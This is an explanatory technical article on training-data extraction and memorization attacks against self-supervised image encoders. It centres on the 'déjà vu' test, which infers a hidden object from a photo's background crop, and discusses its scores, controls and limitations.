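# Training data extraction attacks on self-supervised and embedding models

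## What encoders are and what it means to extract their training data

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings because inputs with similar content get similar embeddings, and a computer can compare embeddings far faster than photographs. An encoder has no component that turns an embedding back into an input, but its parameters can still retain details of individual training examples. Training data extraction means recovering all or part of such an example from the trained model.

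The training sets are very large, and much of their content comes from ordinary people. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta image encoder with 6.7 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Its main training set holds 1.689 billion images, which the team selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the risk of extraction from such data with an encoder that links a person's face to the place or activity in one particular photo. Someone with access to the model could then learn where that person was.

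### Comparing embeddings

Similarity between two embeddings is usually measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nearest-neighbour search ranks a collection of embeddings by their similarity to a query and keeps the top k.

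Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, and a photo of a patch of water gets the embedding (4, 3). Four other images are available for comparison.

| Image | Embedding | Cosine similarity to (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan, first photo | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Black swan, second photo | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| Pelican | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| Bicycle | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |

With k = 3, the neighbours are two black swans and a pelican, so a majority vote gives "black swan", even though the query showed only water. It is harder to determine whether such an answer reveals anything about a training image, and most of the experiments on encoders depend on that question.

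Cosine similarity discards the information in an embedding's length, so (8, 6) would get the same neighbours as (4, 3). Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that one recent training method gives shorter embeddings to ambiguous images.

### How an encoder learns from crops

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task derived from the data itself. For images, the task is often to match crops of the same image. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, which takes two random crops from each image, resizes them, distorts their colours, blurs them and feeds both to the same encoder. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the two embeddings become more alike. Without the colour distortion, the network could match crops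 by colour distribution alone, since crops of one photo tend to share one. DINOv3 takes ten crops of each image, two large and eight small.

An encoder can match all crops perfectly by giving every image the same vector, but the embedding is then worthless. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) also describes a milder form, in which the embeddings differ but occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Joint-embedding training, which includes all these methods, therefore needs both the matching task and some way to prevent collapse.

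VICReg shows the two jobs most plainly. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, minimise a weighted sum:

$$\ell = \lambda\, s + \mu\, v + \nu\, c$$

The term *s* is the mean squared distance between the embeddings of the two crops. The term *v* grows when the standard deviation of any coordinate over a batch of images falls below 1, which stops the embeddings from becoming equal. The term *c* grows when two coordinates vary together, which keeps the encoder from storing the same information repeatedly. For ImageNet, a standard research collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the weights λ and μ are 25 and ν is 1. The DINO models instead train a student network to match a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the student's.

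Researchers disagree about the anti-collapse term. Balestriero and LeCun argue that embeddings should follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and Das and Chaudhari reply that this target conflicts with the matching term. The matching term matters more for extraction. Random crops fall anywhere, so one crop of a photo may show only water and the other only a black swan, but training still pulls their embeddings together. Across a whole dataset, this teaches the encoder a useful association between water and waterbirds, but hundreds of passes through the same photo may also teach it to associate that particular patch of water with that particular swan. Meehan and colleagues call the second effect déjà vu memorization and test for it by inferring the object in a training image from its background.

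### The contrastive loss and CLIP

SimCLR prevents collapse by comparing each crop with crops of other images. The loss goes back at least to a 2016 paper by Sohn, who called it the multi-class N-pair loss, and *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) made it popular under the name InfoNCE. For a crop *i* whose partner is crop *j*, Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

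where *z* stands for an embedding, sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar candidates from dissimilar ones. The sum runs over every other crop in the batch, the true partner included. It is a multiple-choice test, and the fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. A batch of 4,096 images yields 8,192 crops, so each crop has 8,191 candidates. A collapsed encoder would score them all equally, which makes the fraction 1/8,191 and the loss about 9. A clear match brings the loss down towards zero.

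CLIP, an OpenAI model, applies the same test to images and captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The encoders embed a batch of N pairs, and the cosine similarities between every image and every caption form an N × N table. CLIP's batches have 32,768 pairs, so the table has more than a billion entries. Training raises the N entries on the diagonal, which compare each image with its own caption, and lowers the rest. The loss is the average of the losses for picking the right caption for each image and picking the right image for each caption.

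Siméoni and colleagues class CLIP as weakly supervised because the captions supply information from outside the image. An attacker can also use the captions, which are part of the training examples and far easier to guess or find than an exact patch of pixels. Radford and colleagues did not consider overfitting a major concern with so much data, and they altered the images only by random cropping. But a model can generalise well on average and still retain a small number of individual image-caption pairs.

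### Backbone and projector

Most SSL encoders have two parts during training. The backbone is the main network, and the projector is a few layers on top of it whose output goes into the loss. In VICReg, the backbone outputs 2,048 numbers and the projector turns them into 8,192. After training, practitioners usually discard the projector and use the backbone's output.

Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, report that discarding the projector can raise classification accuracy on ImageNet by more than 30 percentage points, even though its layers are the ones that learned to match the crops. They attribute the gain to a misalignment between the matching task and the encoder's later use. The projector removes whatever differs between crops, such as lighting or position, while the backbone keeps more information about the input.

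So one model gives two embeddings of the same picture, one before the projector and one after it, and they may leak training data differently. Meehan and colleagues use the projector's output by default. An outsider can use that output only if the encoder's developer also published the projector. CLIP has a single linear projection on each encoder, which stays in use because it maps into the space that images and captions share.

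### Getting data out of a network that cannot generate

An attacker can prompt a language model with the opening of a training document and read the continuation. An encoder returns only a vector, so the attacker needs another way to turn vectors into pictures or facts. Three methods are in common use, and the choice of method affects what a successful attack proves.

Retrieval from a public set is the simplest method. The attacker embeds a collection of images from outside the training data and looks up the nearest neighbours of a query, as in the toy example. The output is always one of the attacker's own images. It can show that the hidden object was probably a black swan, but it cannot be a copy of the training photo unless the public set contains a duplicate.

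Meehan and colleagues trained a separate generative model, the decoder, on their public set to produce new images from embeddings. The decoder learned from that set what swans look like, so it will add plausible feathers whether or not the embedding carries any information about them. A sharp image is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the embedding contains the details shown.

In optimisation over pixels, the attacker starts from noise, computes its embedding, changes the pixels slightly to move the embedding closer to a target, and repeats. This needs no public set, but very different images can produce nearly the same output. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic comparison of reconstruction attacks, shows images from one early attack on classifiers. The images look like random noise, yet a separate classifier assigns them to the intended class with over 90% confidence.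 Later attacks penalise unnatural images or search only among the outputs of an image generator, though using a generator brings back the decoder's problem.

### Membership, attributes and near-copies

The weakest result is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given example was in the training data. The attacker already has the whole example and learns only whether the model was trained on it. This can still do harm if, for example, the dataset consists of patients with one disease.

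The next kind of information an attacker can extract is an attribute, a fact about a training example that the attacker did not already know, such as the kind of object in it or its colour. An attribute can be correct without being specific; "black swan", for example, fits thousands of photographs.

A near-copy is an output close enough to one particular training example to single it out from others of the same kind. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, distinguishes attacks that produce a generic representative of a class from attacks that reconstruct a specific example. A convincing picture of an average swan is generic, even if the target photo showed a swan. Wen and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an attack must reconstruct a dataset as large as the original. They measure both how close the outputs are to the training examples and what share of those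 examples the outputs cover. A single near-copy of a photo of someone would matter a good deal to that person and score well on closeness, but it would have almost no coverage.

Embedding inversion does not belong on this scale because it recovers information from an embedding vector, whereas training data extraction recovers information that must have been in the model's parameters. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, define inversion as recovering the input behind a given embedding, and list it separately from membership inference. That input might be a private message written long after training ended. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) inverted text embeddings from commercial OpenAI and Mistral models. They did not establish whether their test sentences had been in either company's training data, and did not need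 to for their purpose.

Accurately reconstructing an image from an encoder's output is not evidence that the encoder memorized anything, because the output can contain as many numbers as the image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) pairs DINOv2 with a new decoder and reconstructs images about as faithfully as the autoencoder behind Stable Diffusion. The decoder receives 256 vectors for each 256 × 256 pixel image. In the base version of DINOv2, each vector has 768 numbers, for a total of 196,608, which is also the number of colour values in the image. An attacker who has only one summary vector has a much harder job.

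### What the attacker holds

Results also depend on what the attacker starts with. Someone who steals a database of embeddings has only the vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) points out that attacks on such vectors often assume the attacker also has a large set of leaked text-embedding pairs or knows which encoder produced the vectors. The paper introduces a way to identify which encoder a search system uses, from a list of known candidates, by sending the system tailored queries.

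With black-box access, also called query access, the attacker can submit inputs and see their embeddings, which is enough to embed a public dataset or train a decoder. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters and can compute the gradients that make optimisation over pixels practical. White-box access is a strong assumption for an encoder behind a commercial interface, but a realistic one for CLIP or DINOv3, because OpenAI and Meta published the weights.

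The last asset an attacker may have is part of the training example itself, and attacks differ most in how realistic this assumption is. The déjà vu test requires the exact pixels of a background crop. Meehan and colleagues concede that these are harder to obtain than a text snippet that might have been in a language model's training data, and they present their work as evidence of memorization rather than a full account of the privacy risk. Attackers also differ in what they know about the data in general. Wen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can use images of the same person from one who knows only that the dataset contains faces.

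### Guesses that need no memorization

Someone who had never seen the photo would guess from the patch of water that it showed a waterbird, and would often be right. Meehan and colleagues give the example of a crop that shows a basketball player, where the hidden object is probably a basketball. An encoder learns thousands of such regularities, as it should, because they make it useful. This kind of inference relies on dataset-level correlation, and it works on photos that were never in the training set.

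The fair comparison is therefore with a reference model trained on similar data without the image in question. Chance is too low a baseline, because an encoder that learned only correlations will do far better than random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If both models identify the black swan, correlation explains the answer. If only the model trained on the photo does, and this happens across many photos, the more likely explanation is that its parameters retain something specific to those photos. Near-copies need the same check, because any model trained on a dataset in which every waterbird is a black swan could produce a fair likeness.

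The comparison requires training a second DINOv3 on different photographs, which few people who might want to test the model for memorization could afford. Siméoni and colleagues trained the original for a million iterations, with each batch spread over 256 GPUs.

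## Inferring the foreground of a training image from its background

Meehan and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on different photographs, then tried to name the object in a training photo from a piece of its background. Training a second model was feasible because they worked with ImageNet rather than billions of Instagram posts. They posted the paper in April 2023 and published it at NeurIPS that year. Later nearest-neighbour tests of encoders build on its design.

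### Defining déjà vu memorization

A model exhibits déjà vu memorization when it holds information so specific to one training image that part of the image is enough to recover details elsewhere in it, and those details go beyond what anyone could infer from correlations in the data. The definition covers an object's colour, shape and position as well as its kind. For example, a model would meet it if background patches revealed a hidden object's red colour far more often than correlations alone would allow.

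The condition about correlation is the hard one to check. If 𝒫 is the distribution that the training images come from, the chance of getting the black swan right by correlation alone is

$$p_{\text{corr}} = \Pr_{A \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\text{object}(A) = \text{black swan} \mid \text{crop}(A) = \text{water}\big]$$

This is the share of black swans among all photos whose background crop shows water. Nobody can calculate it for one exact patch of water, because that patch may occur in only one photo. Meehan and colleagues therefore use a definition they can test. They call an association a correlation if other models, trained on similar data without the photo, would probably make it too, and memorization if not.

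Research on classifiers has a close relative of this idea. Wen and colleagues give the version due to Feldman, which scores how much a training algorithm 𝒜 memorizes example *i* of a dataset 𝒟:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

This means training the model many times with the example and many times without it, then comparing how often it gets the label right. Doing this separately for every photo in ImageNet would take too many training runs, so Meehan and colleagues instead train two models and test all their photos on the same two.

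### Dividing ImageNet

The ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 images, some of which have a bounding box, a rectangle around the main object. The boxes make it possible to cut out background automatically. According to the paper's appendix, 456,567 images have boxes, although the main text gives the number as around 150,000. The appendix describes four subsets.

| Subset | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
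| A, the target set | Half of the images with boxes | Trains the target model |
| B, the reference set | The other half | Trains the reference model |
| X, the public set | 500,000 images without boxes | Supplies the neighbours |
| C | The remaining 324,600 images | Extra training data for either model |

The largest experiments train each model on 500,000 images, so A and B have to be topped up with images from C. Some images from C can end up in both training sets. This does not compromise the test, because it only queries images with boxes, and each of those is in only one model's training set.

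Suppose one photo of the black swan is in A, and the photographer took several others at the same pond. If those also went into A, the target model could have learned about the pond from them. But they were just as likely to go into B, where they would help the reference model. Over many thousands of photos, these chance effects roughly cancel out, leaving the effect of training on the photo itself, but they may not cancel out for any single photo.

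Both models have the same architecture and training settings. In the main experiments, the backbone is a ResNet-101, a widely used image network, and training lasts 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set), as in the original VICReg and SimCLR papers.

### From a patch of water to a label

The test of a single training photo has five steps.

1. Cut out the largest background crop that does not overlap any bounding box. Skip the photo if the crop is smaller than 100 × 100 pixels.
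2. Embed the crop with the target model, using the projector's output.
3. Embed all 500,000 public images with the same model and find the 100 whose embeddings lie closest to the crop's. The measure here is ordinary straight-line distance, not cosine similarity.
4. Take the most common label among the 100 neighbours as the answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reference model.

If the model has memorized the link between this water and this swan, it embeds the crop near black swans. It also embeds the public photos of black swans there, although it never trained on them, because it has learned what black swans look like in general. The attack therefore depends on good generalization as well as memorization, and would fail on an encoder that had memorized the photo but could not recognize other black swans.

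Meehan and colleagues used 100 neighbours because their smallest training set has 100 images per class. They found similar results for any number above 50 and below the number of training images per class.

They also compute a confidence for each answer. If $p_c$ is the share of the 100 neighbours with label *c*, then

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Its value is 0 when all 100 neighbours have the same label and falls as the labels become more mixed. The formula does not use the true label, so if all 100 neighbours had the same wrong label, the answer would be wrong with the highest possible confidence.

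The counts in the following example are invented. They show how the vote might go for the patch of water.

| Label of neighbour | Target model (invented) | Reference model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Black swan | 70 | 10 |
| Goose | 20 | 20 |
| Water snake | 10 | 40 |
| Pelican | 0 | 30 |
| **Majority label** | **Black swan** | **Water snake** |
| **Confidence** | **−0.80** | **−1.28** |

*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, by Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, shows a training photo for which the target model's neighbours give the label "black swan" and the reference model's give "water snake". These two majority labels are real, but the counts are illustrative. Both models place the crop among animals that live in or near water, which the background alone would suggest. Only the target model's neighbours are mostly black swans, so the test counts the photo as memorized. The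 paper's main subject is how to measure memorization without training a second model.

Meehan and colleagues introduce the black swan example with a weaker comparison than their full test, using one model and two photos. The water in the training photo is enough to infer a black swan, while the water in a photo the model has never seen is enough to infer only some kind of waterbird. But the unseen photo may have been harder. The full test rules out this explanation by keeping the photo the same and changing the model.

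### How often the answer was right

For VICReg, the target model's answers were correct for nearly 95% of the photos in the most confident 1%. That 1% is between about 750 and 2,300 photos, depending on which count of boxed images is correct, less those with too little background. An attacker could pick them out without a reference model or knowing any true labels, since confidence depends only on the neighbours. Meehan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use confidence to focus on the most vulnerable photos.

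But 95% is not the amount of memorization, since some of those photos will have backgrounds that give the object away to any good encoder. The measure of memorization is the déjà vu score. Each model ranks the photos by its own confidence and labels its own top *p* per cent, and the score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DV}_p = \text{acc}_{\text{target}}(\text{its top } p\%) - \text{acc}_{\text{reference}}(\text{its top } p\%)$$

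Meehan and colleagues compute the result with each model serving once as the target, then average the two. They usually set *p* to 20, where the gap for VICReg is about at its widest. In their comparison of training methods, VICReg scores 33.2 percentage points at that level. If each model labeled the 200 photos it was most confident about out of 1,000, the target model would get about 66 more right than the reference model. If the gap is no wider at 1%, the reference model must get roughly 60% or more of its most confident answers right through correlation alone.

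The top 20% may contain different photos for each model. The score therefore reflects both how many photos are vulnerable and how well an attacker can find them. It does not measure the share of the training set at risk.

Researchers often check for overfitting by training a linear classifier on an encoder's embeddings and comparing its accuracy on training and test images. This check would have missed VICReg's memorization, because the accuracy gap changed little during the later part of training while the déjà vu score kept growing.

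### Comparison with a supervised model

Meehan and colleagues ran the same test on a classifier trained with labels. The classifier had the same backbone and projector as VICReg, plus a final layer that outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and it trained on the same kinds of crops. Its déjà vu score was 8.9.

This is surprising because the classifier seems to have an advantage in this test. Whenever a random crop of the swan photo contained only water, the classifier was still trained to predict "black swan". VICReg was trained without labels, yet the attacker could infer the label from it much more reliably than from the classifier.

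Meehan and colleagues do not claim to know why some training methods lead to so much more memorization than others. One possible reason is that self-supervised encoders keep much more background detail than supervised ones do, as Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) found in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. To connect a particular patch of water with a particular swan, a network must distinguish that patch from other water, and a classifier has little need to preserve the difference.

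The comparison is somewhat uneven because the classifier's embedding in this test is its list of 1,000 class scores, while VICReg's has 8,192 numbers. One self-supervised method, BYOL, also scored slightly below the classifier, so the result does not hold for self-supervised learning in general.

### Sorting the photos into four groups

Meehan and colleagues estimate how many photos are at risk by comparing the two models' answers on the same photo. Each comparison has four possible outcomes.

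| Group | Target model's answer | Reference model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Right | Wrong |
| Correlated | Right | Right |
| Misrepresented | Wrong | Right |
| Unassociated | Wrong | Wrong |

The misrepresented group contains the photos that only the reference model labels correctly. That model never trained on them, so its success is probably luck, and similar luck must put some photos into the memorized group. After 1,000 epochs of VICReg training, the memorized group held more than 15% of the photos, while the misrepresented group stayed under 5% in every setting. Meehan and colleagues subtract the second share from the first to correct for luck, and conclude that VICReg had memorized at least 10% of its training set. The memorized group was much smaller for the supervised model.

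The subtraction has a simple meaning. Let *m*, *c* and *r* be the shares of memorized, correlated and misrepresented photos. The target model's accuracy over all the photos is *m* + *c*, the reference model's is *r* + *c*, and the difference is

$$(m + c) - (r + c) = m - r$$

The 10% is therefore also the gap in accuracy between the two models when both are scored on all cases, not just their most confident ones. It is a sound estimate of an average effect, but it doesn't show which photos were memorized, since up to a third of the group labeled memorized could be there by chance.

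The estimate probably misses some memorization. A photo whose background reveals the object counts as correlated even if the target model has memorized it. The test also checks only class labels, so a photo in the unassociated group could still leak the colour of the object.

However, the 10% applies only to the photos that Meehan and colleagues tested, which all had a bounding box and a background crop of at least 100 × 100 pixels. This excludes photos in which the swan fills the frame. The paper extends the figure to the whole training set, which assumes that it also holds for the excluded photos.

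### What the retrieved images show

An attacker can also look at the neighbours instead of counting their labels. Meehan and colleagues do this for two photos of dams, using SimCLR encoders. In one, the background crop includes part of a concrete structure, and both the target model and the reference model retrieve dams. In the other, the crop shows only water, and the reference model retrieves things commonly found in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, but the target model retrieves only dams.

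The yellow garden spider shows a similar contrast across more photos. Seven of the ten crops on which both models were most confidently right clearly show the zigzag band these spiders weave into their webs. The ten crops on which the models' confidence differed most are nearly all blurred background with no trace of a spider.

Some neighbours match the training photo in ways that its label does not record. ImageNet has only one class for badgers, but the VICReg target model correctly retrieves European badgers for two badger photos and American badgers for two others. For photos of aircraft carriers, the crop contains only sky or water, yet the neighbours show the ship from the same angle as the original, either the side or the front. The reference model's neighbours reveal neither the species nor the angle.

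These examples are less well controlled than the label test. The reference model does not retrieve badgers for these crops, so its results do not indicate which species of badger correlation alone would have selected. Once memorization has brought a crop's embedding close to those of badgers in general, the visible grass or light might be enough to favour American badgers. A fair test would compare the two species over many photos for which both models retrieve badgers.

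To choose the dam and spider examples, Meehan and colleagues ranked classes by the accuracy gap between the two models. They avoided classes with many human faces, which ruled out basketball, bobsled and tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands. They also looked for classes with at least ten strongly memorized and ten strongly correlated photos. Within the chosen classes, they picked photos using a fixed rule based on confidence, not by eye. The resulting examples are among the clearest cases in the dataset.

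Meehan and colleagues chose the badger and ship examples by hand. They took the 40 photos in each class with the most confident predictions and looked for a feature that ImageNet does not label, such as species or angle. They then picked two photos with one version of the feature and two with the other. Without labels for these features, they had little alternative. However, four photos out of 40 show only that such a match can happen and don't establish how often it does.

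Under the standard that Wen and colleagues set for reconstruction attacks, an attacker may generate extra outputs and keep the best, provided that the selection uses no information about the target data. Selection by the target model's confidence meets that condition, so a real attacker with the same crops and public images could achieve the 95% result. The condition rules out selection by the difference between the two models, which uses the true labels, and looking through the original photos for a suitable feature.

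### Turning neighbours into a new picture

The public images can also be used to generate a new picture. Meehan and colleagues do this with a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM), which Bordes and colleagues built to show what an embedding contains. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. RCDM uses a supplied embedding to guide every step, so the finished image should have nearly the same embedding.

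RCDM can generate many different images from one embedding because the noise differs each time, and comparing these images helps show what the embedding records. If a dog faces left in every sample, the embedding probably records the direction. If the dog's pose varies, the embedding does not determine the pose, and the decoder is filling it in. Using this method, Bordes and colleagues found that backbone embeddings keep an animal's pose and size, while projector embeddings lose much of that information.

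To check whether the samples were faithful, they also ranked 50,000 validation images by how close their embeddings were to each sample's. With DINO as the encoder, the image whose embedding was used to generate the sample almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.00. Its average rank was 1.16 with SimCLR and 5.65 with a supervised network.

That check used the embedding of the whole photo, which the déjà vu attacker does not have. Meehan and colleagues have to approximate it:

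1. Embed the background crop with the projector and find its five nearest public images.
2. Compute the backbone embeddings of those five images.
3. Average the five embeddings.
4. Give the average to an RCDM trained on the public set.

The projector links the crop to its hidden object more strongly than the backbone would, but the decoder receives only the average embedding of five public photos, not an embedding of the training photo or the crop. The training photo influences the result only through the choice of those five.

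The maximum amount of information in that choice is easy to work out. There are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ ways to choose five images from 500,000, and

$$\log_2 \binom{500{,}000}{5} \approx 88 \text{ bits}$$

This is 11 bytes, which is more than enough to identify one photo in a catalogue of every photo ever taken, but far too little to describe the swan's feathers or the ripples around it. Any such detail in the output comes from the public photos and what RCDM learned about them.

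### What "reconstruction" means here

Meehan and colleagues describe their method as a way to reconstruct training images and compare it with both attribute inference and data reconstruction. One version of the paper attributes the black swan pictures to RCDM, while the NeurIPS proceedings version calls them a "KNN visualization", which would make them existing public photographs. The proceedings version also changes the heading "Visual reconstruction" to "Visualization".

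The second term fits the evidence better, because the attack recovers attributes of the original: the output can have the right object, species and pose. Meehan and colleagues write that the five neighbours are often a very good approximation of the original in these respects. But a different photo of a European badger in the same pose would match just as well, so the match is not evidence of a near-copy. Meehan and colleagues compare their pictures with the originals by eye, which Wen and colleagues consider too subjective to be the only measure of a reconstruction.

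If the hidden part of a photo shows a person at a clinic or a protest, the type of place may itself be sensitive, and an attacker could learn it without recovering the exact pixels. The 33-point gap is good evidence that an encoder can leak such facts about its training images.

### What an attacker would need

The largest practical obstacle, which Meehan and colleagues concede, is obtaining the crop's exact pixels. Someone who has them usually has the rest of the photo too. An exception would be a photo whose owner cut a person out before publishing it, if the uncut version was already in the training set.

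The paper's example of harm also involves inferring the surroundings from a person's face, whereas its experiment infers the foreground from the background. The inference may well work both ways, but the label test does not measure this, or what happens if the attacker has a different photo of the same face.

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024) objects to three other assumptions: the test needs labelled images from the same distribution as the training data, it relies on cropping, which not all self-supervised methods use, and it assumes that each image belongs to a single class. The need for labels matters more to a researcher measuring memorization than to an attacker, who can look at the neighbours. The need for similar images limits both. The public set here is another part of ImageNet, with about 500 images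 per class on average. If it contained no images of black swans, the search could not return one, however much the encoder had memorized.

Their alternative, SSLMem, uses neither labels nor a public set. It takes two altered versions of a photo, x′ and x″, and measures the distance *d* between their embeddings. Averaged over many alterations and training runs, the score is

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(g(x'), g(x''))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(f(x'), f(x''))\big]$$

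where *f* is an encoder trained on the photo and *g* is one trained without it. The score is high if training on the photo brought its versions much closer together than they would otherwise be. Wang and colleagues can apply this to encoders that learn by filling in masked patches, and they find the highest scores for unusual images. But their test starts from the complete photo. It can establish that an encoder memorized the black swan picture without giving an attacker any means of finding out that there was a swan in it.

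## How the choice of crop and the structure of classes affect success

The result of the déjà vu test depends partly on which part of a photo the attacker starts from and which answers count as correct. A crop that shows a basketball court makes the task easy for any good encoder. The task is also easier when the possible answers form a short list that is certain to include the right one.

### Which photos have a usable background

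Meehan and colleagues require a background crop of at least 100 × 100 pixels, because a smaller one would have too little resolution for a meaningful embedding. In a photo with one bounding box, the largest crop that avoids the box is always a strip along a full side of the picture, either to the left or right of the object or above or below it.

The minimum size excludes photos based on the object's position as well as its size. In a photo 500 pixels wide and 375 high, a centred box slightly larger than 300 × 175 leaves less than 100 pixels on every side, so the photo is excluded even though the box covers only about 28% of it. A box of 400 × 375 against one edge covers 80% of the photo but leaves a strip 100 pixels wide, which is enough for the photo to be included. Since photographers tend to put their subject near the centre, the test probably omits many ordinary pictures of animals and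 objects.

The bounding boxes also miss some objects. *Time for a Background Check! (2020)* shows ImageNet photos in which only some of the ants have a box, so the "background" still contains ants. This has little effect on the déjà vu score, because the reference model gets the same crop and can recognize the same ants. The photo then counts as correlated rather than memorized.

Most image collections have no boxes. For these, Meehan and colleagues suggest using the lower left corner of each photo, which usually misses a centred object. When they varied the number of training epochs and the size of the training set, corner crops gave roughly the same trends as background crops but slightly lower estimates of memorization. They think this is probably because some corners include part of the object. If a wing extends into the corner of the swan photo, the reference model can also predict "black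 swan", so a photo that would have counted as memorized counts as correlated instead. The corner method is therefore a conservative way to look for memorization in data without boxes, though it still needs class labels.

### What a background reveals without memorization

Image classifiers can sometimes identify an object from the background alone. In *How Far Is Too Far? (2026)*, six representative models identified the right class in 13.3% of background-only images on average. The best of 35 models had the right class among their top five answers about 40% of the time. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

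*ImageNet-Hard (2023)* reports a higher figure. Classifiers could still label 45.23% of ImageNet images correctly with the main objects masked, if someone chose the best zoom for each image. That is an upper limit, since an attacker would not know the best zoom. A mask also shows the object's approximate size and position, which a background crop does not.

The dam and garden spider photos that Meehan and colleagues chose show how a crop that excludes an object can still contain evidence of it. A strip beside a dam can include part of its concrete wall. The bounding box around a garden spider doesn't enclose its whole web, so the web's zigzag band can remain in the crop.

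Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe two other predictable classes. A kitchen with a stove suggests a microwave, and sky, water and poles suggest a gondola. They compared three ways of predicting the class from the background, and all three had the same five most predictable classes. But on individual photos, the reference models they tested agreed only about 40% of the time. The finding that gondolas are easy to guess is therefore fairly safe, but a claim that a model memorized one particular gondola photo is much less so, because another reference model might have guessed the class correctly.

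### Why ImageNet's classes make the attack easier

The public set has the same 1,000 classes as the training data, and each photo has one correct label, so a computer can score hundreds of thousands of answers without human review.

It also makes the attack easier to carry out. The attacker knows that the hidden object belongs to one of 1,000 classes and has hundreds of examples of most of them. If the classes are equally common, naming the right one supplies only

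$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

of information. Someone searching a random collection of web photos would have no such guarantee that the right answer was there. Meehan and colleagues also gave every class the same number of training images, so their results do not show how the attack performs on objects that are rare in the training data.

The score also depends on where the boundaries between classes fall. ImageNet has separate classes for the black and gold garden spider and the European garden spider, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues mention as easy to confuse. If the target model predicts the right spider and the reference model predicts the other one, the test counts the photo as memorized, even though correlation alone was enough to infer a garden spider. With a single class for both spiders, the same photo would count as correlated. The déjà vu score therefore measures memorization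 relative to a particular list of classes, and a 33-point gap on ImageNet might be larger or smaller with a different list.

### How many neighbours to use

Varying *k*, the number of neighbours that vote, from about 50 to the number of training images per class makes little difference. Meehan and colleagues checked this with 300 training images per class.

A simple calculation shows why a small *k* is unreliable. Suppose that 30% of the public images around a crop are black swans and that seven other classes make up 10% each. With one neighbour, the answer is right 30% of the time. With 100 neighbours, treated as random draws, the expected count is 30 for black swans and 10 for each rival. The lead over any one rival averages 20, with a standard deviation of

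$$\sqrt{100\,\big(0.3 + 0.1 - (0.3 - 0.1)^2\big)} = 6$$

so black swans win the vote more than 99% of the time.

A small *k* also makes confidence less useful. Five votes can split in only seven ways, from all five for one class to one each for five classes. Confidence then has only seven possible values, so thousands of photos would tie and an attacker could not use confidence to pick out the most vulnerable 1%.

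If *k* is too large, the right class doesn't have enough public images to fill the vote. Even if all of the roughly 500 black swans in the public set were closer to the crop than anything else, they would make up only half the vote at *k* = 1,000, and 500 geese could tie with them. If *k* is the size of the whole public set, every photo is assigned to the class with the most public images.

### Details within a class

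The public set also limits which details an attacker can recover beyond the class. Meehan and colleagues could retrieve European badgers for some photos and American badgers for others because their public set had both. If it had contained only European badgers, the search would have returned the wrong species for an American badger, and the attacker could not have detected the error from the result. Similarly, an attacker can infer the angle of the aircraft carriers only if the public photos show ships from several angles.

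Chance matches are also much more likely than in the label test, because there are only two species. If each retrieved badger were equally likely to be either one, about 20 of the 40 photos that Meehan and colleagues looked through would match by chance, and they needed only four for their illustration.

Meehan and colleagues trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, so their experiments cannot show whether an encoder leaks facial details. An attacker interested in people would also need a public dataset that varied in relevant attributes such as clothing or location.

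### When the right class is missing

If the public set has no black swans, the label test counts the swan photo as a failure, even if the embedding contains enough information to identify the bird. Meehan and colleagues used the same public set in all their tests, so they did not measure how quickly accuracy falls as the public images become less like the training data. An attacker with a large and varied collection might do well without knowing the classes in advance, but they did not test this.

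A photo can also be unlike the rest of its own class. Wang and colleagues found that encoders memorize such unusual images more strongly, but the déjà vu test could miss some of them. If a strange photo of a swan has an embedding far from those of other swans, the nearest neighbors of a crop from it may not be swans either, so their vote could fail to identify the class.

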